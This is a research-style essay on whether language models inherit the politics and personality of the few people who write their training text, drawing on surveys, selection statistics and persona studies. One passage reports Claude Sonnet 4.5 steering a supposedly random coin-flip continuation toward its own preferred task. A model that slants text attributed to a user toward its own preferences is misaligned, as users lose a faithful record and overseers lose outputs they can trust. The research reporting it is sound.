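# Who writes the text that language models learn from, and whether models inherit the writers' values

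## The argument and its premises

Large language models learn to produce text from text that people wrote, and most people write very little of it. One explanation of why the models answer moral and political questions as they do starts from this imbalance. People choose whether to write and publish, so writers are not a random sample of the population. According to the argument, they hold similar views and are unusually high in openness, a personality trait that covers curiosity, imagination and a liking for new ideas. The argument's conclusion is that a model trained on their text takes on both the views and the trait.

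Neuman, Coleman and colleagues (2025), in *Amazing, They All Lean Left*, collected twelve papers from 2022 to 2025 on the politics of language models, all of which found a lean to the left. They propose four overlapping causes, only one of which is the make-up of the training text. The others are human raters who reward inclusive and inoffensive answers, the dominance of liberal theories in academic ethics, and companies' wish to avoid controversy. Academic ethics presumably reaches a model through text too, so its influence is hard to separate from that of the training text.

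### How a model learns from text

A training corpus is the collection of text from which a model learns. OpenAI described the corpus of GPT-3, a model from 2020, in more detail than companies usually give now, and *Who Authors the Internet?* (Kuntz and Silva, 2023) summarises that description. About 60 percent of the training text came from Common Crawl, a nonprofit's copy of the web. Another 22 percent came from pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three upvotes, 16 percent from two collections of books, and 3 percent from English Wikipedia. OpenAI drew more often on the sources it considered better, so these shares are not proportional to the sources' sizes, and a sentence in Wikipedia counted for more in training than a sentence on an average web page.

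Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next, and repeats this across the corpus. This procedure trains the model only to match the text closely, and truth and good character play no direct part in it.

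Training on the corpus produces a base model. The Manhattan Institute, an American think tank, notes in an analysis of political bias that base models tend not to follow instructions, so companies do not normally offer them to users. A base model given a question may continue with more questions. Developers turn it into an assistant through post-training, in which they train it further on example conversations, on the preferences of people or other AI systems between rival answers, and on rewards. Almost everyone's impression of a model's values comes from talking to a model after post-training, so everyday experience is a poor guide to what came from the corpus.

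*AI-generated stories favour stability over change* (2025), a study of stories generated by OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, likens a language model to a weather model. Meteorologists model winds and temperatures to predict the weather, and a language model similarly models its corpus. On this view, the model's slant should follow that of its corpus, even where the corpus differs from the world. The study also makes the stronger claim that models amplify the biases in their training data, which the weather comparison does not support.

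### What openness is

Psychologists commonly describe personality with the Big Five, a set of broad traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness. Soto and John, in *The Next Big Five Inventory (BFI-2)*, divide openness into intellectual curiosity, aesthetic sensitivity and creative imagination. They rename it "open-mindedness" because people outside psychology often take openness to mean sociability. They also distinguish it from intelligence.

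Their questionnaire has 60 statements, twelve for each trait. EMERGE's *Big Five Inventory-2*, an online listing of the measure, gives the wording and the scale, from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). Two of the openness statements are "Is original, comes up with new ideas" and "Has little interest in abstract ideas". The scoring key for the *BFI-2-XS*, a much shorter version, reverses the statement about abstract ideas, so strong disagreement with it counts towards openness.

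Reverse-scored statements guard against bias from people who agree with whatever they read. In the 60-item version, half of the statements for each trait are reverse-scored, so a person who marks 5 throughout scores 3, the midpoint. In the older inventory, only two of the ten openness statements were reverse-scored, so the same person would have scored 4.2 on openness. Where researchers compared groups with the older version, part of any difference in openness could come from how readily each group agrees with statements.

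Neither sample statement mentions politics, and a person can love abstract ideas while wanting lower taxes and stricter borders. So a finding that writers are high in openness would not show that they are liberal. It would be even weaker evidence that they agree with one another, since people who like a wide range of ideas might well agree less than others do.

### Versions of the argument

Most of the people who have put the argument forward did so in essays and newsletters, and they disagree about what the models inherit.

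Secretorum's *The Soul of the Writer*, a blog essay from the time of GPT-4, disputes the idea that language models mirror humanity. Secretorum grants that some of the noblest minds were writers, but argues that writers as a group include too many loudmouths, know-it-alls, attention-seekers and fanatics, and that a model that learns from them will probably behave the same way. In Big Five terms, this describes people low in agreeableness and has little to do with openness. Secretorum offers no data on writers. The essay also argues that text captures very little of the intelligence behind perception and movement, which evolution refined for far longer than abstract reasoning.

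The prediction that models will be unpleasant fits badly with the chatbots people use. In Marginal Revolution's *We are lucky good LLMs were invented at the time they were*, the economist Tyler Cowen finds the major models friendly, cosmopolitan and socially liberal, and considers this lucky. He is unsure what philosophy they would have had if good models had arrived forty years later. He attributes their values to a corpus with mainly American and Western influences and to the San Francisco subculture of the people who built them. He does not mention writers' personalities. Secretorum and Cowen could both be right if companies train the bad manners away, which could be checked by looking for bad manners in base models.

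The journalist Kelsey Piper comes closer to the argument about writers in *Do AIs think differently in different languages?* (2025). Piper found that chatbots gave secular, egalitarian answers in all six languages tested, and remarked that with a computer built on the texts of all mankind, "wordcel ideology is really going to come out on top". "Wordcel" is internet slang for a person whose talent is for words. Piper also points to the dominance of modern English text, which is a different cause, since a corpus could be mostly English and still draw evenly on English speakers. Piper mostly likes the result, and considers support for educating daughters as well as sons the right answer.

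The slogan "Liberals Read, Conservatives Watch TV", which others have applied to AI, is the title of a 2021 essay on American media habits by the political commentator Richard Hanania. In its opening lines, reproduced on From the New World's podcast page *Richard Hanania*, he warns that the argument needs "many qualifiers and caveats". Hanania (2025), in *Reading/TV, Podcasts, and Elite Human Capital*, maintains that the thesis has held up and counts the success of right-wing podcasts as a prediction that came true. Douthat (2023), in *Conservative media has an audience problem*, calls the slogan an oversimplification, since conservatives buy enough books to make bestsellers, but accepts that the left relies more on print and the right more on talk and television. Hanania's claim is mainly about audiences. Extending it to training text requires assuming that readers also write more, or that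 publishers write what readers want.

Andrew Gillen takes that step in Minding the Campus' *How Did AI Get So Biased in Favor of the Left?* but thinks another explanation is more likely: social media companies and advertisers suppressed right-leaning content, leaving less of it for models to learn from. Most of Gillen's examples are about how far content spread and how much money it earned, but an article that Facebook hides can stay on the open web, where crawlers can copy it. Gillen would have to show that the suppression led publications to write less, which is plausible for the advertising boycotts but less so for the other examples.

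The fullest version of the argument is *LLMs Will Probably Lean Left Regardless of Who's Right*, from Capital Gains, a newsletter that mostly covers business. It starts with a student who is good at understanding taxes and could become either a tax lawyer or a journalist who writes about tax avoidance. If the student is conservative and wants children and a house, law is the better choice, but the journalist's articles are what end up in the training data. Journalists also read more journalism than other people, which reinforces their shared outlook. The article attributes little of this to differences in ability, because the gap in verbal IQ between left and right is about a fifth of a standard deviation, far too small to account for the imbalance in the media.

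Capital Gains also argues that anyone who wants to change an institution has to describe the alternative and argue for it, whereas people who are content with the institution have no reason to write. For example, opponents of gay marriage began to write about it only after advocates had, so they wrote within the advocates' framing. If this is right, a corpus would lean towards reform even if every citizen were equally ready to write. From the text alone, it is hard to separate this effect from that of who writes, because both produce more progressive documents.

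These essays contain little about openness. It is a possible reason why some people become writers and others do not, but that explanation needs its own evidence. Self-selection may also take a newer form. Astral Codex Ten's *Writing For The AIs* discusses authors, including Cowen, who write with AI readers in mind, which can include arguing for their beliefs in the hope that AI systems will adopt them.

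### Three things "skew" can mean

When people say that a corpus is skewed, they may mean that its average is off, that its range is too narrow, or that some groups are absent. These problems don't always occur together. Suppose a population answers a question on a scale from 1 to 10, with equal numbers at every point, so that the average is 5.5. If the writers are spread evenly from 4 to 10, the average in the text shifts to 7. If half the writers answer 5 and half answer 6, the average stays at 5.5 but the range narrows. If everyone writes except a religious minority of 2 percent, the average moves by less than a tenth of a point whatever that minority believes, but the corpus has no text by its members.

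Claims that models lean left concern their average view. The similarity of the stories in *AI-generated stories favour stability over change* may be an example of a narrowed range, but gpt-4o-mini, which wrote them, went through post-training, so the corpus may not be the cause.

Kuntz and Silva estimate that women wrote 26.5 percent of GPT-3's training text. They gave each source a figure for female authorship and weighted it by the source's share of the text. The figures were 19 percent for Common Crawl, 31 for pages linked from Reddit, 50 for books and 9 for Wikipedia. They stress that these figures are rough. The 31 percent is the proportion of women among Reddit users, who chose the links but mostly did not write the linked pages. The 19 percent is a simple average of figures for patents, Wikipedia and journalism. Women still seem likely to be under-represented, but the exact figure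 of 26.5 percent deserves little weight.

A missing group of contributors is also not quite the same as missing content. Wiki Education's *Wikipedia is missing people and perspectives* (2025) argues that a broader base of contributors notices gaps that others overlook, but adds that being a woman does not make someone an expert on feminism.

### Six premises and what can test them

The full argument needs six premises, and each calls for a different kind of evidence.

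1. **A few people write most of the text.** Counts of contributions per user on large sites can test this, along with surveys that ask people whether they post. A count of accounts is only a proxy, since one person can have several and a corpus may leave a site out.
2. **People who write are higher in openness.** The test is to give the same personality questionnaire to writers and non-writers. Guessing personality from the text itself would be circular if the aim is to learn whether text reveals a temperament.
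3. **People who write hold similar views.** Opinion surveys can compare writers with everyone else. They need to report the spread of answers as well as the average, because a group can lean left and still disagree widely.
4. **Building the corpus keeps or strengthens the skew.** Developers choose sources, weight them and run quality filters, programs that decide which pages are good enough to include. Audits can compare the text before and after those choices.
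5. **A model trained on the text expresses those views by default.** Researchers can put questionnaires to base models. Experiments that change the training text and hold everything else fixed are better evidence, because they can show cause.
6. **Post-training does not remove the views.** The direct test is to question one model before and after post-training.

The argument's claim about personality could be false even if its claim about opinions is true. Writers might share political views because of their education, their jobs or the cities they live in, and not because of their openness. Conversely, a model could inherit a curious and literary manner but no particular politics.

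The argument depends most on premise 5, because the earlier premises only describe writers and their text. One theoretical objection to this premise is that a model able to predict every kind of author need not favour the most common kind. The early evidence also conflicts. Stanford HAI's *Assessing Political Bias in Language Models* describes research from 2023 in which models trained on the internet alone leaned towards the opinions of conservative, less educated and poorer people, while models refined with human feedback leaned towards those of liberal and more educated people. Gillen, drawing on work by the researcher David Rozado, reports that base models lean slightly left and conversational models lean further left.

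In both accounts, post-training pushes models leftward, and Neuman and colleagues also found that it generally increases the liberal lean. So premise 6 can be true without supporting the argument as a whole, because if post-training adds liberal views of its own, we would expect a chatbot to be liberal whether or not its base model had inherited anything from writers.

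## What theory predicts, from who writes to what a model says

Two calculations link writers to models. The first gives the make-up of a corpus when some kinds of people write more than others, and the second predicts what a model trained on that corpus will say after a particular prompt. Both are simple enough to do by hand. The worked example uses assumed correlations, which are round numbers that most psychologists would call small.

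### How much of the text each kind of person writes

Let z be a person's level of some trait, such as openness, in standard deviations from the population average. (On a bell curve, about two thirds of people lie within one standard deviation of the average.) Then:

share of the text by people at level z = share of people at level z × (their average output ÷ everyone's average output)

If the most open tenth of the population writes 2.2 times as much per head as the population as a whole, it produces 22 percent of the text. By the same reasoning, the average openness in the text is the population's average plus a second term, which is the covariance between openness and output divided by average output. Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together, so it is zero if output has nothing to do with openness. Then 1 percent of people could write everything and the text would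 still have about the same average openness as the population. The argument therefore requires a link between openness and output as well as a small number of writers.

Suppose that people's propensity to write follows a bell curve and has a correlation of 0.2 with openness. Suppose also that the 1 percent of people with the highest propensity write all the text, in equal amounts.

Plant and animal breeders select on what they can measure, and they have long had a formula for how much a correlated quantity will change as a result. *Expectation and variance of the estimator of the maximized selection response* gives the change as the intensity of selection times the standard deviation of the second quantity times the correlation. The intensity is the height of the bell curve at the cut-off divided by the proportion selected. The top 1 percent starts 2.326 standard deviations above the average,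 where the curve's height is 0.02665, so the intensity is 2.665. With a correlation of 0.2, the second quantity changes by 0.53 standard deviations.

The average writer in this example is thus about half a standard deviation more open than the average person. About 22 percent of the writers are among the most open tenth of the population, and about 3 percent are among the least open tenth.

These writers still differ greatly from one another. The breeders' theory, reviewed in *The statistical theory of linear selection indices from phenotypic to genomic selection* (Cerón‐Rojas and Crossa, 2022), also gives the variance (the square of the standard deviation) that remains after selection. With intensity k and cut-off τ, the variance of the propensity falls from 1 to 1 + k(τ − k), which is just under 0.10, so writers are nearly all alike in their urge to write. The fall in the variance of openness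 is only 0.04 times as large, because 0.04 is the squared correlation between the two. That leaves openness with a variance of about 0.96 and a standard deviation of 0.98. Nearly three writers in ten are less open than the average person.

Even a much stronger link between openness and writing would not make writers uniform. At a correlation of 0.8, writers would average an implausible 2.1 standard deviations above the population mean in openness, and their standard deviation would still be 0.65 times the population's. If writers do hold similar views, selection on openness is a poor explanation.

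It also matters which correlation a survey measures. The 0.2 in the example is between openness and the propensity to write, which nobody observes directly. A survey is more likely to record whether people write, yes or no. For that case the statistician Meng published an exact formula in 2018, which *Big data, big problems* (2021) restates in a discussion of errors in large surveys:

error in the average = correlation between the trait and being in the sample × √((1 − f) ÷ f) × standard deviation of the trait

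Here f is the fraction of the population in the sample. When 1 percent of people write, the square root is 9.95, so a shift of 0.53 corresponds to a yes-or-no correlation of 0.054. A researcher might dismiss a correlation that small as negligible, but it would be enough to produce everything in the example. A yes-or-no correlation of 0.2 would put the average writer two standard deviations above the population mean.

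### From openness to politics

Now suppose that openness also correlates 0.2 with left-leaning views, and that politics and writing are connected in no other way. Writers' average position is then 0.2 × 0.53, or about 0.11 standard deviations, to the left of the population's. Count people as left-leaning or right-leaning if they are more than one standard deviation from the population's average. The two groups are the same size in the population, but 18.6 percent of writers are left-leaning and 13.4 percent are right-leaning, a ratio of about 1.4 to 1.

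The result depends only weakly on how few people write.

| Share of people who write | Rise in average openness | Writers from the most open tenth | Shift in views | Left-leaning writers per right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.35 | 17% | 0.07 | 1.2 |
| 1% | 0.53 | 22% | 0.11 | 1.4 |
| 0.1% | 0.67 | 27% | 0.13 | 1.5 |

Cutting the number of writers by a factor of 100 nearly doubles the shift, while doubling either correlation doubles it. The argument therefore depends more on a good measurement of how writers differ from other people than on an exact count of writers.

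A ratio of 1.7 to 2.6, close to what some audits of training corpora have found, would require a shift in views of about 0.17 to 0.31. For openness alone to produce that shift, with its link to writing still at 0.2, its correlation with political views would have to be between 0.33 and 0.59. A direct correlation of only 0.07 to 0.12 between left-leaning views and the propensity to write would also be enough. That correlation could come from education, choice of career, reformers' greater need to argue their case, or some other source. Personality is therefore the part of the argument least needed to explain the politics of a corpus.

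These comparisons are approximate, because the ratio depends on how far from the average someone must be to count. With the same shift of 0.11, counting everyone to the left or right of the average gives a ratio of 1.2, and counting only people more than two standard deviations out gives 1.7. An auditor whose classifier labels only strongly political documents would therefore find a more lopsided ratio than one who labels everything in the same text. The example also counts people, whereas an audit counts documents, so a few very prolific authors could raise or lower an audit's ratio.

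### A model as a mixture of authors

A model trained on this corpus has no single set of opinions to copy. Hartmann, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of what language models memorise, describe a model's output as a mixture of writing styles. The probability of a piece of text is a sum over authors, in which each author's own probability of producing the text counts in proportion to how common that author's style is in the model's output. The same formula works for groups of authors, such as age groups or speakers of a dialect. *PICLe* (2024), which presents a method for getting a model to adopt a chosen persona, includes the prompt:

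P(answer given prompt) = sum over author types of P(answer given prompt and type) × P(type given prompt)

By Bayes' rule, the last term is proportional to the type's share of the training text times the probability that an author of this type would have written the prompt. The selection formula gives the first factor. The second can outweigh it, since a paragraph of legal prose suggests a lawyer wrote it even if lawyers wrote very little of the corpus. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) gave this view of prompting a theoretical basis by showing that a model can learn to infer a hidden concept behind a prompt when its training text is a mixture of simple random processes.

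In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) imagined an encyclopedia written by equal numbers of three types of author. Type A authors believe one set of statements, type B authors believe another, and the third type believes both, even where they contradict each other. He generated 10,000 articles, each containing ten statements by a single author, and trained a small neural network on them without author labels.

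When the network produced new articles, 31 percent were consistent with a type A author, 33 percent with type B and 36 percent only with the third type, close to the proportions in the encyclopedia. A simple classifier applied to the network's internal state partway into an article identified the author's type with 98 percent accuracy. When Andreas set the internal state to its average for type A articles, the network produced type A statements 89 percent of the time.

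The network thus learned three outlooks and the signs that distinguish them, although nobody had labelled the authors. Andreas concludes that where authors disagree, there is no reason to expect the model as a whole to believe anything about the disputed statement. This complicates the idea that a model "inherits" its writers' values. The model learns something closer to a catalogue of outlooks, and the prompt does much to determine which one shapes the answer. However, text on the web is much messier than text from three types of author with tidy lists of beliefs, and Andreas acknowledges that real models infer authors much less cleanly.

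### What models can tell about an author

The mixture works this way only if models pick up authors' traits from their text. *Language Models Model Us*, a project from the 2023–4 winter session of the MATS research programme, tested this with essays that users of the dating site OKCupid wrote in 2012. GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI chat model, read about 300 words by each author and guessed gender correctly 86 percent of the time and ethnicity 82 percent. It was right about whether the author had a college education 79 percent of the time, against about 56 percent for a baseline that used only the overall proportions. It did no better than the baseline on age and worse on sexual orientation, where it scored 67 percent although 93 percent of the authors were in the largest group.

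People describe themselves in dating profiles, which makes the task easier. When the researchers removed profiles with words that gave away the author's gender, accuracy on gender hardly changed. It fell to 80 percent, still far above chance, on a separate set of student essays on fixed topics.

Politics is harder to detect. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o and a small Llama model to guess whether the writers of posts on a debating site and Reddit were Republicans or Democrats. They scored the guesses with F1, a measure of accuracy on which random guessing gets 0.5 here and perfect guessing gets 1. From a single text, which for Reddit meant all of a user's comments in one forum, GPT-4o scored only 0.62 on Reddit and 0.65 on the debating site. When the researchers combined its most confident guesses about each Reddit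 user, it scored 0.80 from non-political text alone. On the debating site, posts about religion revealed a person's party almost as well as posts about politics did, and posts about science and health were also informative.

Lee and colleagues chose their Reddit users from people whose comments were popular in a strongly partisan forum, so ordinary users' politics are probably harder to infer. Still, the gap between one text and many suggests that a chatbot can infer little about a person's politics from a short question. It can infer more about their education, and from that it can also infer their politics if the two are correlated in the corpus.

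Such inferences can rest on stereotypes. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six leading models on a case where the author's age went against the stereotype, and they got the age wrong. It also describes work by Wyss and Overdorf, who removed the true author from a list of candidates and found that models tended to pick someone from the same demographic group. A model that relies on stereotypes might link education to liberal opinions more strongly than the two are linked among real authors, which would add a skew absent from the corpus.

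The traits a model infers about a user also affect what it says. Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, found that models were more likely to shift factual answers towards a conservative view when the user seemed older, and towards a liberal view when the user seemed younger. A model that had learned to imitate a mixture of authors would do this if people tend to talk to others who share their outlook. Training that rewards models for pleasing the user would produce the same shift, and this finding alone is not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

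### Why an assistant may sound like an educated author

A chatbot continues a dialogue in which one party asks questions and the other gives informed, polite and well-organised replies. That style signals who is speaking, because the people who write this way in the training text are disproportionately experts, teachers, journalists and other professionals. If educated people who write online lean left, a model that imitates their style may take on their politics too. Other qualities that developers want in an assistant, such as care to avoid giving offence, may also be more common in left-leaning text.

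A hypothetical example shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose that educated professionals wrote 10 percent of a corpus, and that 70 percent of them would give the liberal answer to some question, compared with 40 percent of the other authors. Over the whole corpus, the liberal answer's share is 43 percent. Now suppose that a prompt is 18 times as likely to occur in text by an educated professional as in text by anyone else. Given that prompt, professionals' weight in the mixture rises from 10 percent to two thirds, and the liberal answer's share rises to 60 percent.

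So a model could lean left after training on a corpus that leans right. The left-right ratio of the whole corpus may be a poor guide to an assistant's answers, and the politics of the authors it most resembles should matter more. If those authors had the same politics as everyone else, changing their weight would not change the model's politics.

*The Persona Selection Model*, by Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives the most developed account of how an assistant gets its character. In their account, a base model learns to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional ones and earlier AI systems. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, and users deal mainly with that character. Each training example is evidence about what sort of character would give that reply to that question, and training shifts the model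 towards characters of that sort.

This account predicts that training a model on one trait should also bring in others that accompany it in text. In one case, researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it also began to state that the United States has 38 states, which was true in the 1880s. Nothing in that training mentioned states. The bird names were evidence of a nineteenth-century speaker, and the model adopted other traits of such a speaker. This does not show that training a model to sound educated makes it liberal, but that would involve the same kind of inference from one trait of a speaker to others.

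Marks and colleagues also cite work by Lu and colleagues, who found a direction in models' internal activity that tracks how much a model behaves like an assistant. The Assistant sits at one end, near helpful, professional human characters. The same direction exists in the base models, where it appears to represent people of that kind. This is the best evidence so far that post-training draws on a particular sort of author, though the Assistant could resemble professionals in manner without sharing their politics.

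They are unsure how complete their account is, and one of their own experiments suggests that a mixture of authors describes base models better than models that have had post-training. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message that promised one of two tasks depending on a coin flip, and had the model continue it, starting with how the coin landed. In one version, the model wrote the outcome that led to its preferred task 88 percent of the time and the other outcome 1 percent of the time. The base model usually gave each outcome about half the probability, as a model of human writers should. Post-training had evidently put the Assistant's preferences into text that was supposed to be the user's.

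### How a small majority becomes a unanimous answer

In the invented example, the liberal answer has a probability of 60 percent, but how often users see it depends on how the system chooses its answers. If it draws them at random in proportion to their probabilities, about six in ten will be liberal. If it always takes the most likely answer, every answer will be liberal, and a 60–40 split among authors becomes 100–0. Many systems fall between these two, using a setting called temperature to favor the more likely answers while still drawing at random. At a temperature of one half, a 60–40 split becomes about 69–31.

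Always picking the likeliest answer can turn very weak selection into a consistent lean. If writers are shifted left by 0.11 standard deviations, about 54 percent of them are to the left of the population's average. If the public divides evenly on fifty questions and writers divide 54–46 to the left, a system that always picks the likeliest answer gives the left-leaning one all fifty times, although hardly any individual writer would. The procedure exaggerates whichever view most writers hold, so it gives the right-leaning answer every time on questions where writers lean right.

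Post-training can have a similar effect. When developers train a model on people's preferences between answers, they commonly add a penalty for straying too far from the starting model. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) derives the result for a choice between two answers. The trained model's probability for an answer is proportional to the starting model's probability times *s*^(1/β), where *s* is the share of people who prefer that answer and β is the strength of the penalty. In practice, this raises *s* to the 10th or 100th power. If the starting model finds both answers equally likely and raters split 60–40, the 10th power gives the more popular answer a probability of about 98%.

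The formula also shows that a heavy skew from the corpus can survive training even when most raters disagree with it, if the penalty β is strong enough. Suppose that the starting model, because of its corpus, gives one answer 99 percent of the time, while 60 percent of raters prefer the other. With β at 1, the trained model still gives the first answer 98.5 percent of the time. With β at 0.1, it does so about 63 percent of the time, and with β at 0.01 it gives the raters' preferred answer essentially every time. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls the extreme case "preference collapse", in which a lopsided starting model leads the trained one to discard minority opinions, and reports it in experiments with two language models.

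Raters may also unintentionally add to the advantage that conventional answers have from being frequent in the corpus. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes earlier findings that people who compare answers tend to favour the ones to which a base model assigns higher probability, even when the answers are equally correct.

Models that have lost variety in their answers can still describe the alternatives. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) examines the use of models as stand-ins for survey respondents. A model trained to follow instructions may describe fairly well how opinion divides on a question but give nearly the same answer each time it is asked for one respondent's view. A comparison with base models suggests that post-training is the cause.

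Models do not inevitably collapse onto the most common answer, though. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that model output was sometimes more varied than the human text it was supposed to match, depending on the model and the data, and that further training on examples could correct either too much or too little variety. The 100–0 outcome is best seen as the extreme case of a tendency that developers can weaken.

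### "The prior is not the gears"

A reader who commented on Secretorum's essay about the soul of the writer objected to inferring how models behave from who writes their training text, and summed up the objection as "The prior is not the gears". The prior is the distribution of authors that a model learns to imitate, and the gears are the features it learns in order to imitate them, meaning its internal representations of ideas, skills and ways of thinking. Pretraining builds these features, and later training assembles an assistant from them. A model that has to predict all kinds of authors also learns the features of uncommon ones. In the commenter's chess example, if a sufficiently powerful model learns to predict the games of Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, it doesn't matter that most players in its training data are worse.

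This is a good answer to Secretorum. A model trained on a corpus full of loudmouths need not become one, because patient and modest people also wrote some of the text. The reply is also consistent with Andreas's experiment, in which one network could produce any of the three outlooks, and with the finding that instruction-tuned models can describe opinions they never express unprompted. It is a good reason to doubt any argument that infers an assistant's character directly from the average writer.

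It accounts less well for what an assistant will say by default. Chess has a score, so a developer who wants strong play can reward wins until the model draws on its best features. Views on abortion or immigration have no comparable score. If developers train for helpfulness and clear prose without considering a particular political question, the model's answer most likely depends on the associations in the training text between helpful, clear writers and their opinions, and those associations depend on who wrote the text. A skew in the corpus therefore matters most on questions that later training doesn't address.

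The reply also depends on the model having learned the features. This is a reasonable assumption for a view that a few percent of authors hold, but much less so for the views of people who left almost no text. A model can learn about such people from what others wrote, but that teaches it how outsiders describe them. It also may not represent rare outlooks as well as common ones. Hartmann and colleagues suggest using the styles a model has memorised to detect communities that are under-represented in its training data, assuming that models are less likely to memorise infrequent styles.

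An experiment from August 2026 gives some support to each side. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, had an AI model write short first-person reflections that judged documents against a written set of values. They inserted these into about a tenth of the documents in a training corpus, each after a special marker for the assistant. They trained some models on the reflections throughout pretraining and others on the same reflections only in its final stage, then gave all the models identical post-training.

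The models that had seen the reflections from the start ranked truthfulness and justice highest among sixteen values, while all the others ranked learning and creativity highest. They also chose the safer option more often in moral dilemmas that the training had not covered. On that test, they beat the models that saw the reflections late by about 4 percentage points for a smaller model with less training, and by 19 points for a larger model with more. The same post-training therefore produced different priorities depending on the earlier training, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that only the stock of features matters.

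However, the reflections made up only about half a percent of the training text. Such a small share could shape the assistant because post-training selected that voice. When Minder and colleagues used post-training data that did not match the voice, the benefits shrank. The commenter would expect much the same of a rare author. The voice was also artificially consistent and labeled, unlike any group of human writers, so the experiment does not show how much an ordinary change in the mix of human authors would affect the assistant.

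## How few people write online, and who they are

According to the 90-9-1 rule, a rule of thumb among people who run websites, 90 percent of an online community's members only read, 9 percent contribute now and then, and 1 percent write most of the content. Researchers call the general pattern participation inequality. The proportions differ a good deal from site to site, but they matter less for a language model than who the people who write the most are.

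### Heavy posters on Twitter and TikTok

The best counts come from Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, which surveyed people and then looked up what they had posted. *Sizing Up Twitter Users* (Wojcik and Hughes, 2019) did this for 2,791 US adults who used Twitter. The most active tenth wrote 80 percent of the tweets. The median person in that tenth tweeted 138 times a month, compared with twice a month for the median person in the rest of the group. Only 22 percent of American adults used Twitter, so about one adult in 45 wrote 80 percent of American adults' tweets.

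Those heavy tweeters may differ from the public because of who joins Twitter or because of who posts a lot after joining. The survey allows a comparison of the two.

| Share who | US adults | Less active 90% of Twitter users | Most active 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| are Democrats or lean Democratic | 52% | 60% | 61% |
| think immigrants strengthen the country | 57% | 65% | 70% |
| think black people get less fair treatment than white people | 54% | 64% | 64% |
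| think women still face obstacles that men do not | 56% | 62% | 69% |

On party and race, heavy tweeters differed from the public almost entirely because of who joined Twitter. On the question about women, who posted heavily mattered slightly more than who joined, perhaps because 65 percent of heavy tweeters were women, against 48 percent of other users. Twitter users were also younger than the public, with a median age of 40 rather than 47, and more of them had a degree (42 percent against 31). However, the heavy tweeters were a tenth of the sample, or only about 280 people, so the margin of error for them is nine or ten points, and a moderate difference in party could have gone undetected.

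McClain, Widjaya and colleagues (2021), in *The Behaviors and Attitudes of U.S. Adults on Twitter*, surveyed 2,548 users, of whom 1,026 gave their account names. Over three months, the most active quarter of those with public accounts wrote 97 percent of the tweets. The earlier study measured the most active tenth, so this figure doesn't show that tweeting had become more concentrated. The main difference between heavier and lighter tweeters this time was age. Of people who averaged at least 20 tweets a month, 44 percent were under 30, compared with 20 percent of those who tweeted less. The two groups were fairly similar in other basic characteristics.

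Retweets, which repeat someone else's words, made up 49 percent of the tweets from the most active quarter of users. Another 33 percent were replies, and only 14 percent were original posts. A corpus that kept retweets would give extra weight to the people these users retweeted most, but a developer who removed duplicate text would remove most of the retweets.

Posting was just as concentrated on TikTok. Pew Research Center's *How U.S. Adults Use TikTok* (2024) drew on a survey of 2,745 users, 869 of whom gave their account names, and found that the most active quarter had made 98 percent of the public videos. Yet the share who had posted a video was about the same for men and women, for Republicans and Democrats, and for people with more and less education. So participation on a site can be very unequal without much sign that some groups take part more than others.

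The TikTok comparison is weaker than it looks, though, because it counts anyone who had ever posted as a poster. About half of users had posted, and the median poster had put up six public videos. The people who made nearly all of the videos could still differ from everyone else.

All three studies cover only American adults, which leaves out teenagers, foreigners and organisations. They also depend on people's willingness to identify their accounts. In the first Twitter survey, in late 2018, 90 percent of confirmed users agreed, but about 40 percent did in the 2021 study and 32 percent in the TikTok one. Those who agreed may well be less wary, or less embarrassed by their posts, than those who refused.

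### Why some people stay silent

*Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment* (Oswald, Schulz and Lorenz-Spreen, 2025) examines why some readers write and others don't, which post counts don't explain. To observe how this split developed in new communities, the researchers recruited 520 Americans through advertisements on Reddit, a large collection of discussion forums, and randomly assigned them to six private forums. For four weeks in summer 2024, participants could discuss 20 political issues, and they answered weekly questions about how the discussions seemed to them.

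In two of the forums, participants earned $2 for each day they wrote at least one serious comment, up to $40. In another two, the researchers reminded everyone to be civil and switched on Reddit's filters for spam and unwanted behaviour. The last two had neither.

331 people wrote 5,819 comments, and one of them wrote 114. Age, sex and education did not predict who stayed silent, but silent participants were more likely to find the discussion toxic, disrespectful and unconstructive. Among those who commented, men wrote more than women, and people wrote more if they had a strong interest in politics. But commenters also wrote more if they thought the discussion toxic or felt their views were far from the group's.

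Oswald and colleagues think that hostility drives away people who mind it and leaves the discussion to those who mind it less. Twitter data from McClain and colleagues fit this explanation. High-volume tweeters were more likely than other users to have experienced harassment or abuse on the site (24 percent compared with 11 percent), but less likely to call the tone of discussion a major problem (27 percent compared with 42 percent). People who comment a lot may also get more hostile replies and think worse of the discussion as a result. Participants gave their impressions while the discussions were going on, so it is hard to tell whether the impressions or the commenting came first.

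Either way, heavy commenters differed from light ones in being more interested in politics and, probably, more tolerant of conflict. That fits Secretorum's picture of writers as loudmouths better than the picture of them as unusually curious people.

Paying people to take part spread comments more evenly across participants, although a minority still wrote most of them. Reminders to be civil did not change who took part. They had little chance to help, because the discussions were already civil by the researchers' automatic measure of toxicity. Approval from other users also seemed to matter, since people whose comments had received more upvotes than downvotes were more likely to comment again the next day. In a forum where most people agree, that would encourage the majority, though the finding that people who felt distant from the group wrote more points the other way.

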